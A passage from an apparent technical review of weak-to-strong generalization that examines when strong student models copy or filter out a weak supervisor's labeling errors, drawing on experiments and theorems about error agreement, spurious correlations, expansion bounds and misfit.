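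Another explanation is that larger students know more answers, so they will correctly answer more of the items their supervisor gets wrong, even if they are just as inclined as small students to copy a mistake. Burns and colleagues' prompting experiments show how much knowledge grows with size. On seven language tasks, they prompted models with either no examples or five correctly labeled ones. Most sizes did poorly, but the largest models were far more accurate, and prompting them with five examples was competitive with full finetuning on many tasks.

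Goel and colleagues' results can show how large this effect might be. Their students repeated 28% of the supervisor's errors that the ceiling avoided and about 88% of those that the ceiling also made. Suppose that these two rates stay fixed as students grow, and that only the share of supervisor errors the ceiling avoids changes:

| Share of supervisor errors that the ceiling avoids | Student's error agreement |
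|---|---|
| 30% | 70% |
| 48% (Goel and colleagues' average) | 59% |
| 70% | 46% |

Error agreement falls by 24 points from the top row to the bottom, although the rate at which students copy avoidable errors stays at 28%. A fall in error agreement with student size is therefore weak evidence that errors are harder for larger models to imitate. A fall in the 28% rate would be better evidence, but measuring that rate requires sorting the supervisor's errors by whether each student's ceiling avoids them. Burns and colleagues sorted their items only by whether the supervisor was right.

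Burns and colleagues' chess results are harder to explain by the larger students' knowledge alone. If larger students disagreed with the supervisor only when they had a better move, their accuracy would rise as agreement fell. But with the smallest supervisors, accuracy stayed roughly flat as students grew. If agreement fell for those supervisors too, the larger students must have replaced some of the supervisor's wrong moves with other wrong moves, or some of its right moves with wrong ones. Either would mean they were fitting the labels less well, as the researchers propose, without playing better chess.

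### What distillation experiments add

In support, Burns and colleagues cite earlier work on knowledge distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities, usually to compress a large model into a small one. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) studied how closely the student matches the teacher. In some of their experiments, the two networks had the same architecture, so the student could in principle have matched the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights.

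On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, students agreed with teachers of the same design on fewer than 80% of test images, even with many additional training images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best training recipe reached 86% agreement. Even on the training images, one student agreed with a teacher of the same design on only 79% after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000.

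Stanton and colleagues traced the student's failure to match its teacher to optimisation, the process that searches for good weights. When they started the student from a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random ones, it reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. When it started further from the teacher's weights, training settled on a worse solution. The mismatch could even help the student. Furlanello and colleagues found in 2018 that a student can outperform a teacher with the same architecture, and Stanton and colleagues point out that this is possible only because the student doesn't match the teacher perfectly.

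These experiments make it plausible that fitting another model's outputs is hard, and Stanton and colleagues saw the same problem when models judged the sentiment of film reviews. But the experiments explain the effect of student size less well. Enlarging the student barely changed its agreement with a group of teachers, so difficulty in fitting alone should not have made larger language models differ so consistently from smaller ones. Something else has to grow with size, and pretrained knowledge is the most likely candidate, since Stanton and colleagues' image networks had none.

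They also ran a useful control, in which they trained a second student on the outputs of an independent teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. It often agreed nearly as much as the student trained to emulate the first teacher, so much of the measured agreement came from both networks being good at the task. A weak-to-strong version would train one student on each of two equally accurate supervisors, then count how many more errors each student shares with its own supervisor than with the other. This would also control for the general damage from training on wrong labels, which a comparison with the ceiling does not.

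### Later measurements of agreement

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) reports that agreement under plain finetuning fell from 0.90 for small students to 0.87 for large ones. With bootstrapping, which passes labels through models of intermediate size, it fell from 0.88 to 0.75. The direction matches Burns and colleagues' result, but the paper is weak evidence of an independent replication. It describes the same GPT-4-family models and gives several of the same results in nearly the same words, including a rise in median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the confidence loss. It also describes replacing the final layer of models used through OpenAI's API, which would require access to the weights.

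Goel and colleagues' experiments are better evidence, because they used open models and published results for each pair. On average, their students improved from 75.1% accuracy to 82.5%. This means they recovered about 46% of the gap between the supervisors' accuracy and the ceiling (the PGR), close to what Burns and colleagues' larger students recovered on language tasks, though Goel and colleagues' students had the help of the confidence loss.

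The results for individual pairs show that students differ in how readily they follow a supervisor. The table averages over the four supervisors and covers only test items on which supervisor and ceiling disagreed:

| Student | Follows the supervisor when only the ceiling is right | Follows the supervisor when only the supervisor is right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 30% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 41% |
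| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 38% |

Gemma adopted more of its supervisors' avoidable errors and also more of their correct answers on questions its ceiling got wrong, while Qwen adopted fewer of both. Random variation in training doesn't seem to explain these differences, because all three students departed at similar rates from answers that supervisor and ceiling shared. Gemma, the largest student, followed its supervisors most, which reverses the trend Burns and colleagues found, but the students' sizes, between 7 and 9 billion parameters, are too similar to test an effect of scale. Whatever the cause, the comparison shows that how closely a student follows its supervisor can vary separately from the student's own knowledge.

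Students repeated avoidable errors at nearly the same rate whether the supervisor came from their own family (27%) or a different one (28%). Related models may still share more errors overall, but this comparison excludes errors that a student's ceiling also makes.

Yao and colleagues looked at a different kind of inheritance, that of misplaced confidence. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Its calibration error is the average distance from that ideal. Weak labels are usually probabilities, so a student can pick up its supervisor's overconfidence along with its answers. For a two-way task, Yao and colleagues' theorem implies that

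|student's calibration error − supervisor's calibration error| ≤ √(1 − exp(−d))

where d is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the supervisor's. When the student matches its supervisor exactly, d is 0 and the two calibration errors must be equal. A badly calibrated supervisor would therefore produce a badly calibrated student.

The bound is loose unless a student matches its supervisor perfectly. At d = 0.01 it allows a difference of about 0.10, more than twice GPT-2-Base's calibration error of 0.042. In the experiments, the small supervisors were better calibrated than their students, so additional epochs lowered both the students' calibration error and their accuracy. This supports the claim that students converge on their supervisors' confidence, but the experiments include no case of a well-calibrated student becoming badly calibrated.

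### Reasoning tasks

Most of these measurements come from tasks with two possible answers. When a model writes out its reasoning, two wrong solutions can fail for the same reason but end in different answers, or reach the same wrong answer through different reasoning. Researchers have therefore used looser measures of similarity for written solutions.

*CritICL* (2026) collected incorrect solutions from small language models, had another model label what went wrong in each, and grouped the labels into common types. It found that models of the same family fail in similar ways, and that critiques of small models' failures could help larger models reason better. This similarity existed before any training on weak labels, so it is not evidence of copying.

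*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured how closely students' written responses resembled their teachers' after distillation on mathematical reasoning and instruction following. Distillation increased the resemblance compared with ordinary finetuning, but resemblance had only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship with the student's performance. A student can evidently adopt its teacher's way of reasoning without a proportional change in performance, so text similarity is a poor substitute for counting shared errors.

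*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which some rewards were wrong, though the errors did not come from a weaker model. In models that generalised, training reward and test performance climbed together for a long phase. Models whose training reward levelled off quickly had mostly memorised. The best predictor of generalisation was whether a model's written steps logically supported its final answers before this training began. As in Burns and colleagues' reward modelling runs, doing well on the training signal did not always mean doing well on the task. But noisy rewards need not follow a consistent pattern the way a small model's mistakes do, so the result shows that reasoning models can fit a faulty signal, not that they would learn a particular supervisor's errors.

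## How the kind of error changes what the student copies

Two equally accurate sets of weak labels can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues tested this by changing which labels were wrong while keeping the share of wrong labels constant. The student's pretrained knowledge also stayed the same, so differences in the results come from the pattern of the errors.

### Why random errors average out

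Suppose a two-way task has 1,000 training items with 80% accurate labels. The experimenter flips 200 labels at random in one version and the labels of the 200 longest prompts in the other. Assume the student already represents the right answer to every question and can tell a long prompt from a short one.

With random flips, the prompt doesn't indicate whether its label is wrong. About 80% of the labels in any group of similar items are right, so the student does best on new items by giving the right answer a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of about 0.50. It is less confident than it should be, but all its answers are correct. This works even with small groups. A single label has a 20% chance of being wrong, but a group of 11 has only about a 1.2% chance of having mostly wrong labels. The student could lower its training loss further by memorising the 200 flips, but it wouldn't learn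 a rule that applies to new questions.

With the length rule, a student that gives every right answer a probability of 0.8 also has a loss of 0.50. It can cut that loss to nearly zero by giving the right answer for short prompts and the wrong one for long prompts. More data doesn't help, because in a group of 11 long prompts all 11 labels are wrong. On new questions from the same source, a student that learns this pattern repeats all of the labeler's errors and is 80% accurate, for a PGR of 0. The student trained on random flips repeats the labeler's errors only by coincidence.

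### Supervisors that the student can reproduce exactly

Burns and colleagues created both extremes with real model features. They ran the SciQ questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal state for each question as a list of numbers, called features. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of features, without changing the underlying model. The supervisors were probes that used only the first k features and learned from 10,000 correctly labeled items. These supervisors labeled another 13,000 items with a plain yes or no, and the researchers used those labels to train students that had access to more of the features.

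A student of this kind can reproduce its supervisor exactly by using the supervisor's weights on the first k features and zero weights on the rest. The additional features could make it more accurate, but only if it departed from the labels. The students improved little on their supervisors and agreed with them considerably more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement was still below 100%, which the researchers attribute to limited training data and a mild penalty on large weights.

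The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. The students became substantially more accurate than these labels. Agreement also behaves differently with random errors, because the student cannot predict which labels are wrong. Apart from sampling noise, its agreement with the labels cannot exceed their accuracy. For example, a student that is 90% accurate will match 70%-accurate test labels on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of items.

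The mixed case used a supervisor with 300 features and flipped some of its labels at random. A student with all the features roughly matched the supervisor's accuracy before the flips. It apparently copied the systematic errors but not the random ones.

PGR can be misleading for such a mixture, because a student can reach a respectable PGR without correcting any of the supervisor's systematic errors. Suppose the supervisor is 80% accurate and the experimenter flips 20% of its labels, which leaves them 68% accurate. A student that copies the original supervisor perfectly scores 80%. If the ceiling is 90% and the supervisor's performance is taken to be the noisy labels' 68%, PGR is (80 − 68)/(90 − 68), or about 0.55.

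Adding random noise to weak labels doesn't remove their systematic errors. In preliminary tests with ordinary weak labels, Burns and colleagues found that the added noise made strong students reproduce the labels less well, especially early in training, but did not make them more accurate in the end.

Training a linear probe is much simpler than finetuning a whole model, but the researchers found the same broad trends with both when they repeated their main language experiments using probes. The contrast between copyable and random errors therefore probably isn't specific to probes.

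### Six labelers with the same error rate

Next, Burns and colleagues compared six sets of labels on several language datasets. One came from an ordinary weak model. They made the other five by starting from correct labels and flipping enough of them to match that model's accuracy:

| Labels that are wrong | What a student would have to learn to copy them |
|---|---|
| The weak model's own mistakes | The habits of a small language model |
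| Random items | Nothing that carries over to new items |
| The longest prompts | A length threshold |
| The shortest prompts | A length threshold |
| Items on which the strong ceiling is least confident | Which questions are hard for a strong model |
| Items on which the strong ceiling is most confidently correct | Which questions a strong model finds easiest |

PGR varied widely across the six, and so did the benefit of the confidence loss. The researchers also tracked agreement between student and labeler during training. With the weak model's labels, the student often generalised well early in training, then learned the weak model's errors. When the errors followed a rule that was easy to fit, such as flipping the labels on the longest prompts, the student picked them up much faster. With random flips, generalisation often improved throughout training, because the student learned the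 correct pattern in the labels but not the flips.

The order in which the student learns from the weak model's labels suggests that the weak model's errors are learnable but take longer to learn than the task, which the student nearly knows from pretraining. Errors that depend on prompt length form a simpler pattern, so the student needs far fewer examples to learn them.

Of the two labelers built from the ceiling's confidence, the one that flips labels on items the ceiling gets confidently right makes copying easier to detect. The ceiling's own error agreement with that labeler is zero by construction, so if a student gets one of the flipped items wrong, the labels are the likely cause. When the flips fall on items where the ceiling is unsure, its error agreement is probably high even without copying. The flips on confidently correct items are also the most adversarial of the six, because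 they contradict the strong model where its knowledge is most reliable.

### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

A supervisor's errors are easiest for the student to copy when the prompt states the supervisor's answer. Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, in wording such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The question, the weak labels and the student's pretrained knowledge stayed the same, but the student could now predict each weak label perfectly by repeating one word from the prompt.

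| | Original tasks | Weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | PGR about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence loss | PGR about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 90%, a PGR of 0.002 is a gain of 0.06 percentage points, so the students trained with plain finetuning essentially matched their supervisors. The confidence loss helped noticeably on several tasks but little on average.

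This is strong evidence that weak-to-strong generalization depends on errors being hard to predict, and not only on what the student knows. It is also an extreme case, because the added sentence appeared in the test prompts too, so the student always knew its supervisor's view when it answered. The result doesn't show whether finetuning damaged the student's knowledge or only taught it to repeat the stated verdict. Testing the same students without the sentence, or with the opposite verdict in it, would help distinguish the two.

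A cue can also lead a model away from the truth without labels that favor following it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied methods meant to elicit true answers from a model without labels for the task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B one correct and one incorrect solution to each math problem, and marked one of the two at random with an irrelevant feature. In one version, a character in the prompt agreed with the marked solution. In others, the marked solution had extra punctuation or a different tense.

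Performance fell most for the features most salient to the model, and the character's agreement was the most salient of the three. On statements from a fact-checking website, most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. These experiments suggest that some cues are easier to pick up than others, though they involve no weak supervisor. If a supervisor's errors follow such a cue, the student may need little training to copy them.

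### Errors that follow a rule the model cannot learn

If a weak model's output is deterministic, it always gives the same input the same label, so its errors are not strictly random. The length rule is also deterministic, and students learn it quickly. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) distinguished errors that follow a rule from errors that follow a learnable rule. He trained language models from scratch on mathematics problems with an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions, and varied how the wrong answers were chosen.

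His measure is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, as a share of the total for that answer and every wrong answer the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. These are the results for models with 474 million parameters:

| How the training text picks the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
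| At random | 54.9% |
| By a fixed calculation on all the numbers in the problem, which the models failed to learn | 54.8% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |

The fixed calculation is just as deterministic as the one-digit rule, but it had almost the same effect as random errors. The ordering held in models of up to about 3 billion parameters. In another condition, a single false rule applied to every problem of a given type and was as common as the truth. The correct answer's share stayed close to 50% at every model size, so the models showed no preference for the truth over the false rule.

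Krestnikov cautions that a share below 50% may mean that the model is less sure of the correct answer, not that it has adopted the wrong one. Under the one-digit rule, the correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer the rule picked. The correct answer was also favoured, at 55.6%, over a single-rule error of a different design, and he has no tested explanation for this. His models had no earlier training in mathematics, whereas a strong student begins with knowledge that favours the correct answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which errors a model can learn than of how strongly a pretrained student would resist them.

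### A labeler's real errors against random flips

Other experiments compare a real model's mistakes with random label flips at the same error rate. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) trains image classifiers either on labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images to text descriptions, or on randomly corrupted correct labels. It also adds between 10 and 1,000 correctly labeled images. The paper reports AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

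| Images | Share of wrong labels | AUC with random errors | AUC with BiomedCLIP's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue, cancer or not | 27.2% | 0.938–0.958 | 0.841–0.854 |
| Skin lesions, eight diagnoses | 20.5% | 0.782–0.813 | 0.592–0.738 |
| Chest X-rays, 15 separate labels | 28.3% | 0.575–0.600 | 0.619–0.627 |

The tissue images give the cleanest comparison because they fall into two equally common classes. BiomedCLIP's own AUC on them is about 0.84, so the classifiers trained on its labels ended up about as good as BiomedCLIP, while those trained on labels with random errors did far better. On the skin lesions, BiomedCLIP classified each lesion only as malignant or benign, and the researchers applied that label across all eight diagnoses, so some of the gap there reflects missing information rather than copied mistakes.

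On the chest X-rays, random errors were worse than BiomedCLIP's, which shows a limit to averaging. If 2% of 5,000 X-rays show a finding, flipping 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 72 true positive labels and adds about 1,390 false ones. A classifier could still recover the pattern with unlimited images, but 100 positive cases are too few. BiomedCLIP's labels indicated only whether an X-ray looked abnormal, but they were at least correlated with most of the findings.

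These are not weak-to-strong experiments, because the students are smaller than their labeler. BiomedCLIP, which supplied the labels, has about 400 million parameters, and the classifiers trained on them have between 8 and 89 million. The classifiers, most of them pretrained on ordinary photographs, had little medical knowledge that could help them resist the labeler's errors, so a strong student might copy less.

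A language experiment shows that errors can lower accuracy even when most labels of each kind are right. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, finetuned a classifier that picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. It was 86.9% accurate after training on their full set of 2,818 labels. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while replacing 20% with the wrong option that the classifier most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points.

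About four in five labels for each option were still right in both cases, so a student that recognised every text perfectly would have had no reason to change its answers. The wrong labels probably did the most damage on texts where the classifier was already undecided between two options, since a modest number of them can change its answer there. The evidence is thin, however, because Khan and Misri ran each condition only once and identified the confusable options from results on the test items, which may exaggerate the effect. They also didn't test a fixed wrong option chosen arbitrarily, so the extra damage could come from concentrating the errors on one option rather than from that option being easily confused with the right one.

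### Weak supervisors that rely on spurious correlations

Some systematic errors come from spurious correlations in a supervisor's training data, where a cue accompanies the correct answer in most examples but does not determine it. In the image dataset Waterbirds, for example, waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. A supervisor that relies on the background will mislabel many of the waterbirds on land. The student's input also includes the background, so the student can learn the same errors.

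In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) tested this on four image datasets. Besides Waterbirds, they used photographs of faces in which age correlates with gender, objects that correlate with their backgrounds, and cats and dogs that correlate with indoor and outdoor scenes. They drew supervisors and students from five pretrained vision models and trained only the final classification layer. The images that break the correlation form the minority group, which made up 5% or less of each original training set. The researchers varied this share separately in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labeled for the student.

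When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, students outperformed the supervisor by more as the minority share in their own data rose. If the supervisor had instead trained on the original, skewed data, students still outperformed the supervisor when their own data was equally skewed, but by less when it was more balanced. In the researchers' theoretical model, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the minority shares in the supervisor's and students' data, and it can disappear even with unlimited weak labels.

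The supervisor's labels may explain why balanced data would hurt, even though balancing is a common remedy for spurious correlations. Suppose the supervisor is 95% accurate on the majority group and 60% accurate on the minority. If 5% of 1,000 images come from the minority group, about 20 minority images are mislabeled. If 50% do, about 200 are mislabeled, and the background predicts many of those errors, so the student sees more examples of the same mistake.

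Liu and colleagues partly repaired the damage by retraining each student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that penalises disagreement with the weak labels less severely. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models and data. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on the faces to 11.7% on the objects. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by a relative 21.1%. When the supervisor was biased and the student's data was balanced, the confidence filter tended to discard minority images, which fits the explanation that the weak labels on those images caused the harm.

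These results measure accuracy, not error agreement. Even without deliberate bias, a related problem arises when a supervisor labels data unlike its training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that PGR is rarely as high under such a shift as without one.

### What makes an error copyable

On a task with two possible answers, an error is easiest to copy when the student can recognise a group of inputs whose labels are mostly wrong. If 30% of a group's labels are wrong, a student that fits them as well as possible gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and still answers correctly. If 70% are wrong, it answers incorrectly. Krestnikov found that frequency had this effect for false solutions that follow one consistent rule. When false solutions made up 60% of the training data, his models preferred them in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% the models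 preferred them in 90%.

A student can therefore copy almost none or almost all of the errors of a supervisor with 80% accuracy, depending on how those errors cluster. The student also has to be able to learn the clusters from its data. Errors that depend on prompt length are easy to learn, and errors that follow a stated verdict are even easier, but a small language model's mistakes are only partly learnable. Where the student's own knowledge is weak, fewer wrong labels may change its answer.

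Whether a student copies an error thus depends on both the supervisor and the student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical example with two sets of supervisors, each with an average squared error of 5. The student ends with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the supervisors' largest errors lie among the patterns the student can represent.

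## Why a student absorbs some errors and filters out others

Training rewards a student for matching every weak label, including the wrong ones. But researchers have proved that several things can limit this copying, such as gaps in what the student's features can express and a shortage of weak labels. Most of the proofs concern models far simpler than a language model, so whether the results apply to language models depends on whether the proofs' assumptions hold for them.

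### Wrong labels with correctly labeled neighbours

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) use a simple rule about two words as the weak supervisor. The rule labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. The rule can mislabel a favourable review that mentions a horrible villain.

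Whether a student copies a rule that labels reviews by the words "incredible" and "horrible" depends on how the student represents text. A bag-of-words student receives only the count of each word and gives each word a weight. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then matches every weak label, including the wrong ones, and can only guess on reviews that contain neither word. A second student is a linear layer on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. A favourable review that mentions a horrible villain should get numbers close to those of other favourable reviews, so this student has difficulty giving it a different label.

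An earlier bound for rule-based labeling ignores the kind of student. If 20% of the labels are wrong, it guarantees only that the student's error on the labeled reviews is at most 64%. Lang and colleagues get a more useful bound from three definitions:

- The **neighbourhood** of an input is a set of inputs that count as similar to it, such as all fluent paraphrases of a review. If one review is a neighbour of another, the reverse must also hold.
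- A student is **robust** at an input if it gives the input and its neighbours the same label. The strict version requires this for every neighbour, and a looser version allows a small share of exceptions.
- **Expansion** is a property of the data. Take all the labeled reviews of one true class, and separate those with correct weak labels from those with wrong ones. The data expand by a factor g if every large enough group of correctly labeled reviews has many neighbours among the wrongly labeled ones. Specifically, a group containing a share u of the former must have neighbours making up more than g·u of the latter.

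The theorem requires expansion only for groups that a student could produce, namely the correctly labeled reviews on which it is both right and robust.

Suppose a class has 1,000 reviews, 200 of them wrongly labeled, and g is 0.8. A student that is robust everywhere gets all 800 correctly labeled reviews right. At least 160 of the wrongly labeled reviews have neighbours among those 800, and a robust student must give them the same label as their neighbours, which is the true one. It therefore repeats at most 40 of the 200 wrong labels. To repeat all 200, it would have to misclassify more than half of the 800. That would add far more training errors than it removed, so even a student trained only to match the weak labels has a lower training error if it predicts the true ones.

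The general bound uses the share of wrong weak labels in the class (a), the share of weak labels that the student contradicts (d) and the share of inputs at which it is not robust (n):

student error ≤ d + a·(1 − 1.5g) + 2a·n / (1 − 2a)

The bound applies when a is below one half and the student fits the labels reasonably well, meaning that it contradicts the weak label or is not robust on at most (1 − a + 3ga)/4 of inputs. In the example, this limit is 0.32. If the student contradicts exactly 160 labels, the bound on its error rate is 0.16 − 0.04, or 12%, compared with the supervisor's 20%. Lang and colleagues call such an improvement pseudolabel correction. The bound is looser than the 4% from counting directly because it has to cover students that get as few as three quarters of the correctly labeled reviews right.

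For a two-way task and a fully robust student, the theorem also limits copying. The earlier relation between agreement and accuracy can be rewritten as

student error = d + a·(2e − 1)

where e is error agreement. Combining this with the bound gives e ≤ 1 − 0.75g. With g at 0.8, the student can repeat at most 40% of its supervisor's errors. With g near zero, it could repeat all of them. Errors that depend on prompt length are close to this second case, since paraphrases of a long prompt are usually long too and so have the same wrong labels.

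Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews from IMDb. They generated neighbours with a paraphrasing model and used GPT-4 to write some paraphrases that contained the word matching the review's true sentiment. The student was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT features. The error rates below are the worst of five training runs, and the bound is a tighter version of the one above:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
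|---|---|---|
| Expansion factor | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Wrong weak labels | 11% | 33% |
| Weak labels the student contradicts | 12% | 29% |
| Upper bound on student error | 5% | 37% |
| Student error | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's errors on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones, as the bounds suggested. These figures imply an error agreement of roughly 14% for negative reviews and 59% for positive ones, though the worst run may not be the same in each row. The student also learned to classify reviews that the rule left unlabeled, with error rates of 16% and 29%.

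The evidence is limited to one task, and the expansion factors may be too high. Finding the group with the fewest neighbours is computationally intractable, so the researchers retrained the student on many samples and took the lowest expansion they found. The bound also cannot predict copying where nobody knows the correct answers, because measuring expansion requires knowing which weak labels are wrong.

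### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to how badly it fits the weak labels. They treat each model as a function that outputs a number, and measure the distance between two functions by their average squared difference. A model's error is its distance from the true function. The misfit is the distance between the trained student and its supervisor. Their theorem is

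student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

It relies on four assumptions:

1. The student trains with squared loss.
2. The functions that the student can learn form a convex set, which means that if it can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them.
3. Training finds the function in this set that is closest to the supervisor, measured over all inputs and not just a sample.
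4. The true function is in the set.

The second assumption holds when researchers train only a model's last linear layer. The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor.

The proof treats each function as a point, and the functions the student can learn as a convex region that contains the truth. The supervisor may lie outside this region, and training places the student at the point in the region nearest to the supervisor. The line from the student to the supervisor and the line from the student to the truth must then form an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving slightly towards the truth, and it would stay inside the region because the region is convex. In a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees, the square of the longest side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. Here the square of the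 longest side is the supervisor's error and the other two squares are the student's error and the misfit, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

For example, suppose the truth is at (0, 0) and the student can reach only points on the horizontal axis. A supervisor at (1, 2) has an error of 1² + 2² = 5. The student ends at the nearest point on the axis, (1, 0), so its error is 1 and the misfit is 4. It inherits all of the horizontal part of the supervisor's error and filters out the vertical part. A supervisor at (2, 1) also has an error of 5, but its student ends at (2, 0) with an error of 4.

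Measuring misfit doesn't require correct answers, so the theorem offers a way to estimate improvement on tasks people cannot check. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit. They also proved a version for students that can only approximate the truth and see a limited number of weak labels. This version adds error terms to the bound, and those due to limited data shrink only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes sixteen times as many labels.

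A large misfit indicates improvement only if the student has fit the labels as well as it can. A barely trained student also disagrees with its supervisor, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will improve on the supervisor. A lower squared error also doesn't always mean fewer repeated mistakes. If the supervisor gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.6, squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.36, but both models still classify the answer as correct.

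### Inherited and filtered error

Li and Cai drop the assumption that the student can represent the truth. They consider a student whose learnable functions form a flat space, such as all linear combinations of a fixed set of features. Even with correct labels, this student has some remaining error, which they call A. With weak labels,

student error = A + inherited error

improvement over supervisor = filtered error − A

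The student can be worse than its supervisor when its own limitations add more error than it filters out.

Their example of equally accurate sets of supervisors works as follows. A is 2, and each set has one supervisor with a squared error of 8 and one with a squared error of 2, for an average of 5. Each supervisor's error lies entirely inside or entirely outside what the student can represent:

| | Supervisor error | Position of the error | Student error |
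|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 8 | Outside | 2 |
| | 2 | Inside | 4 |
| Second set | 8 | Inside | 10 |
| | 2 | Outside | 2 |

The students' average error is 3 for the first set and 6 for the second. In the first set, the less accurate supervisor produces the better student because the student cannot represent any of that supervisor's mistakes. Choosing a supervisor by accuracy alone would therefore give a worse student here.

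Li and Cai use a separate example to show that unlabeled data cannot always settle the choice. The inputs have three independent features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the student can use only u and z. A supervisor that predicts 2u + z + v therefore produces a student that predicts 2u + z. The misfit is 1, from the discarded v. Consider two possible truths:

| True function | Supervisor error | Student error |
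|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

In the first case, the supervisor was right about v, and the student has thrown away correct information. In the second, the supervisor was wrong about v, and the student has removed part of its error. The inputs, both models' predictions and the misfit are the same in the two cases, so no amount of unlabeled data can distinguish them. For this kind of student,

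improvement = misfit − 2 × average(truth × discarded part)

When the student can represent the truth, the last term is zero and the improvement equals the misfit. Otherwise, calculating the improvement requires estimating that term from correct labels or other knowledge about the truth. This matters for the problem that motivates weak-to-strong research because a student's disagreement with its supervisor looks the same whether the student has discarded a mistake or a correct answer it cannot represent.

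The clean division into inherited and filtered error also requires the student to find the closest fit to its labels. Suppose that the right answer is always 1 and a student's training halves whatever labels it receives. With correct labels, the student outputs 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25. With a supervisor that wrongly outputs 2, the student outputs 1 and has no error, because the supervisor's mistake cancels the student's own bias.

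### Regularization and better features

Training often includes a penalty that has a similar shrinking effect. In ridge regression, a linear model minimises its squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a supervisor and a student that are both trained this way, the supervisor on noisy versions of the correct labels and the student on the supervisor's predictions. If the supervisor's penalty is too small, the supervisor fits some of the noise in its labels. The student's penalty can then remove part of that noise.

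In this setup, the best penalty for the supervisor is the variance of the label noise multiplied by the ratio of features to training examples. With 500 features, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, it is 0.25. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above this value, the student cannot outperform the supervisor. If it is below, a student with more examples than features does better than the supervisor as long as the student's penalty is positive but not too large. A student with more features than examples needs a penalty in an intermediate range to do better, and in some settings no penalty works. These results hold in the limit of very large models and datasets, with features that are independent and normally distributed.

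Moniri and Hassani's second mechanism, unlike this one, requires the student to have information that the supervisor lacks. In their model, pretraining gives the student a direction in feature space that partly matches the true function, and the student's penalty is weaker along that direction. The student's error falls by an additional amount proportional to ζ², where ζ is the correlation between the pretrained direction and the true function. In simulations where the supervisor's penalty was already optimal, the student could outperform the supervisor when ζ was high, but never when it was low.

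In both cases, the student filters out some errors more than others. The penalty shrinks everything the student learns from the supervisor, but good pretrained features protect the correct part from most of that shrinkage. An error along the protected direction would shrink just as little, so this account predicts that students will copy mistakes that resemble what pretraining has taught them to expect.

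### Features that change during training

In most of the accounts so far, the student's features stay fixed, but finetuning a whole network changes them. Moniri and Hassani's third mechanism allows for this change in a small neural network, on a task that combines an easy component and a hard one. They compare the task to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, where vocabulary and grammar are specific to the language but fairly simple to learn, while logical reasoning is difficult but useful across many tasks.

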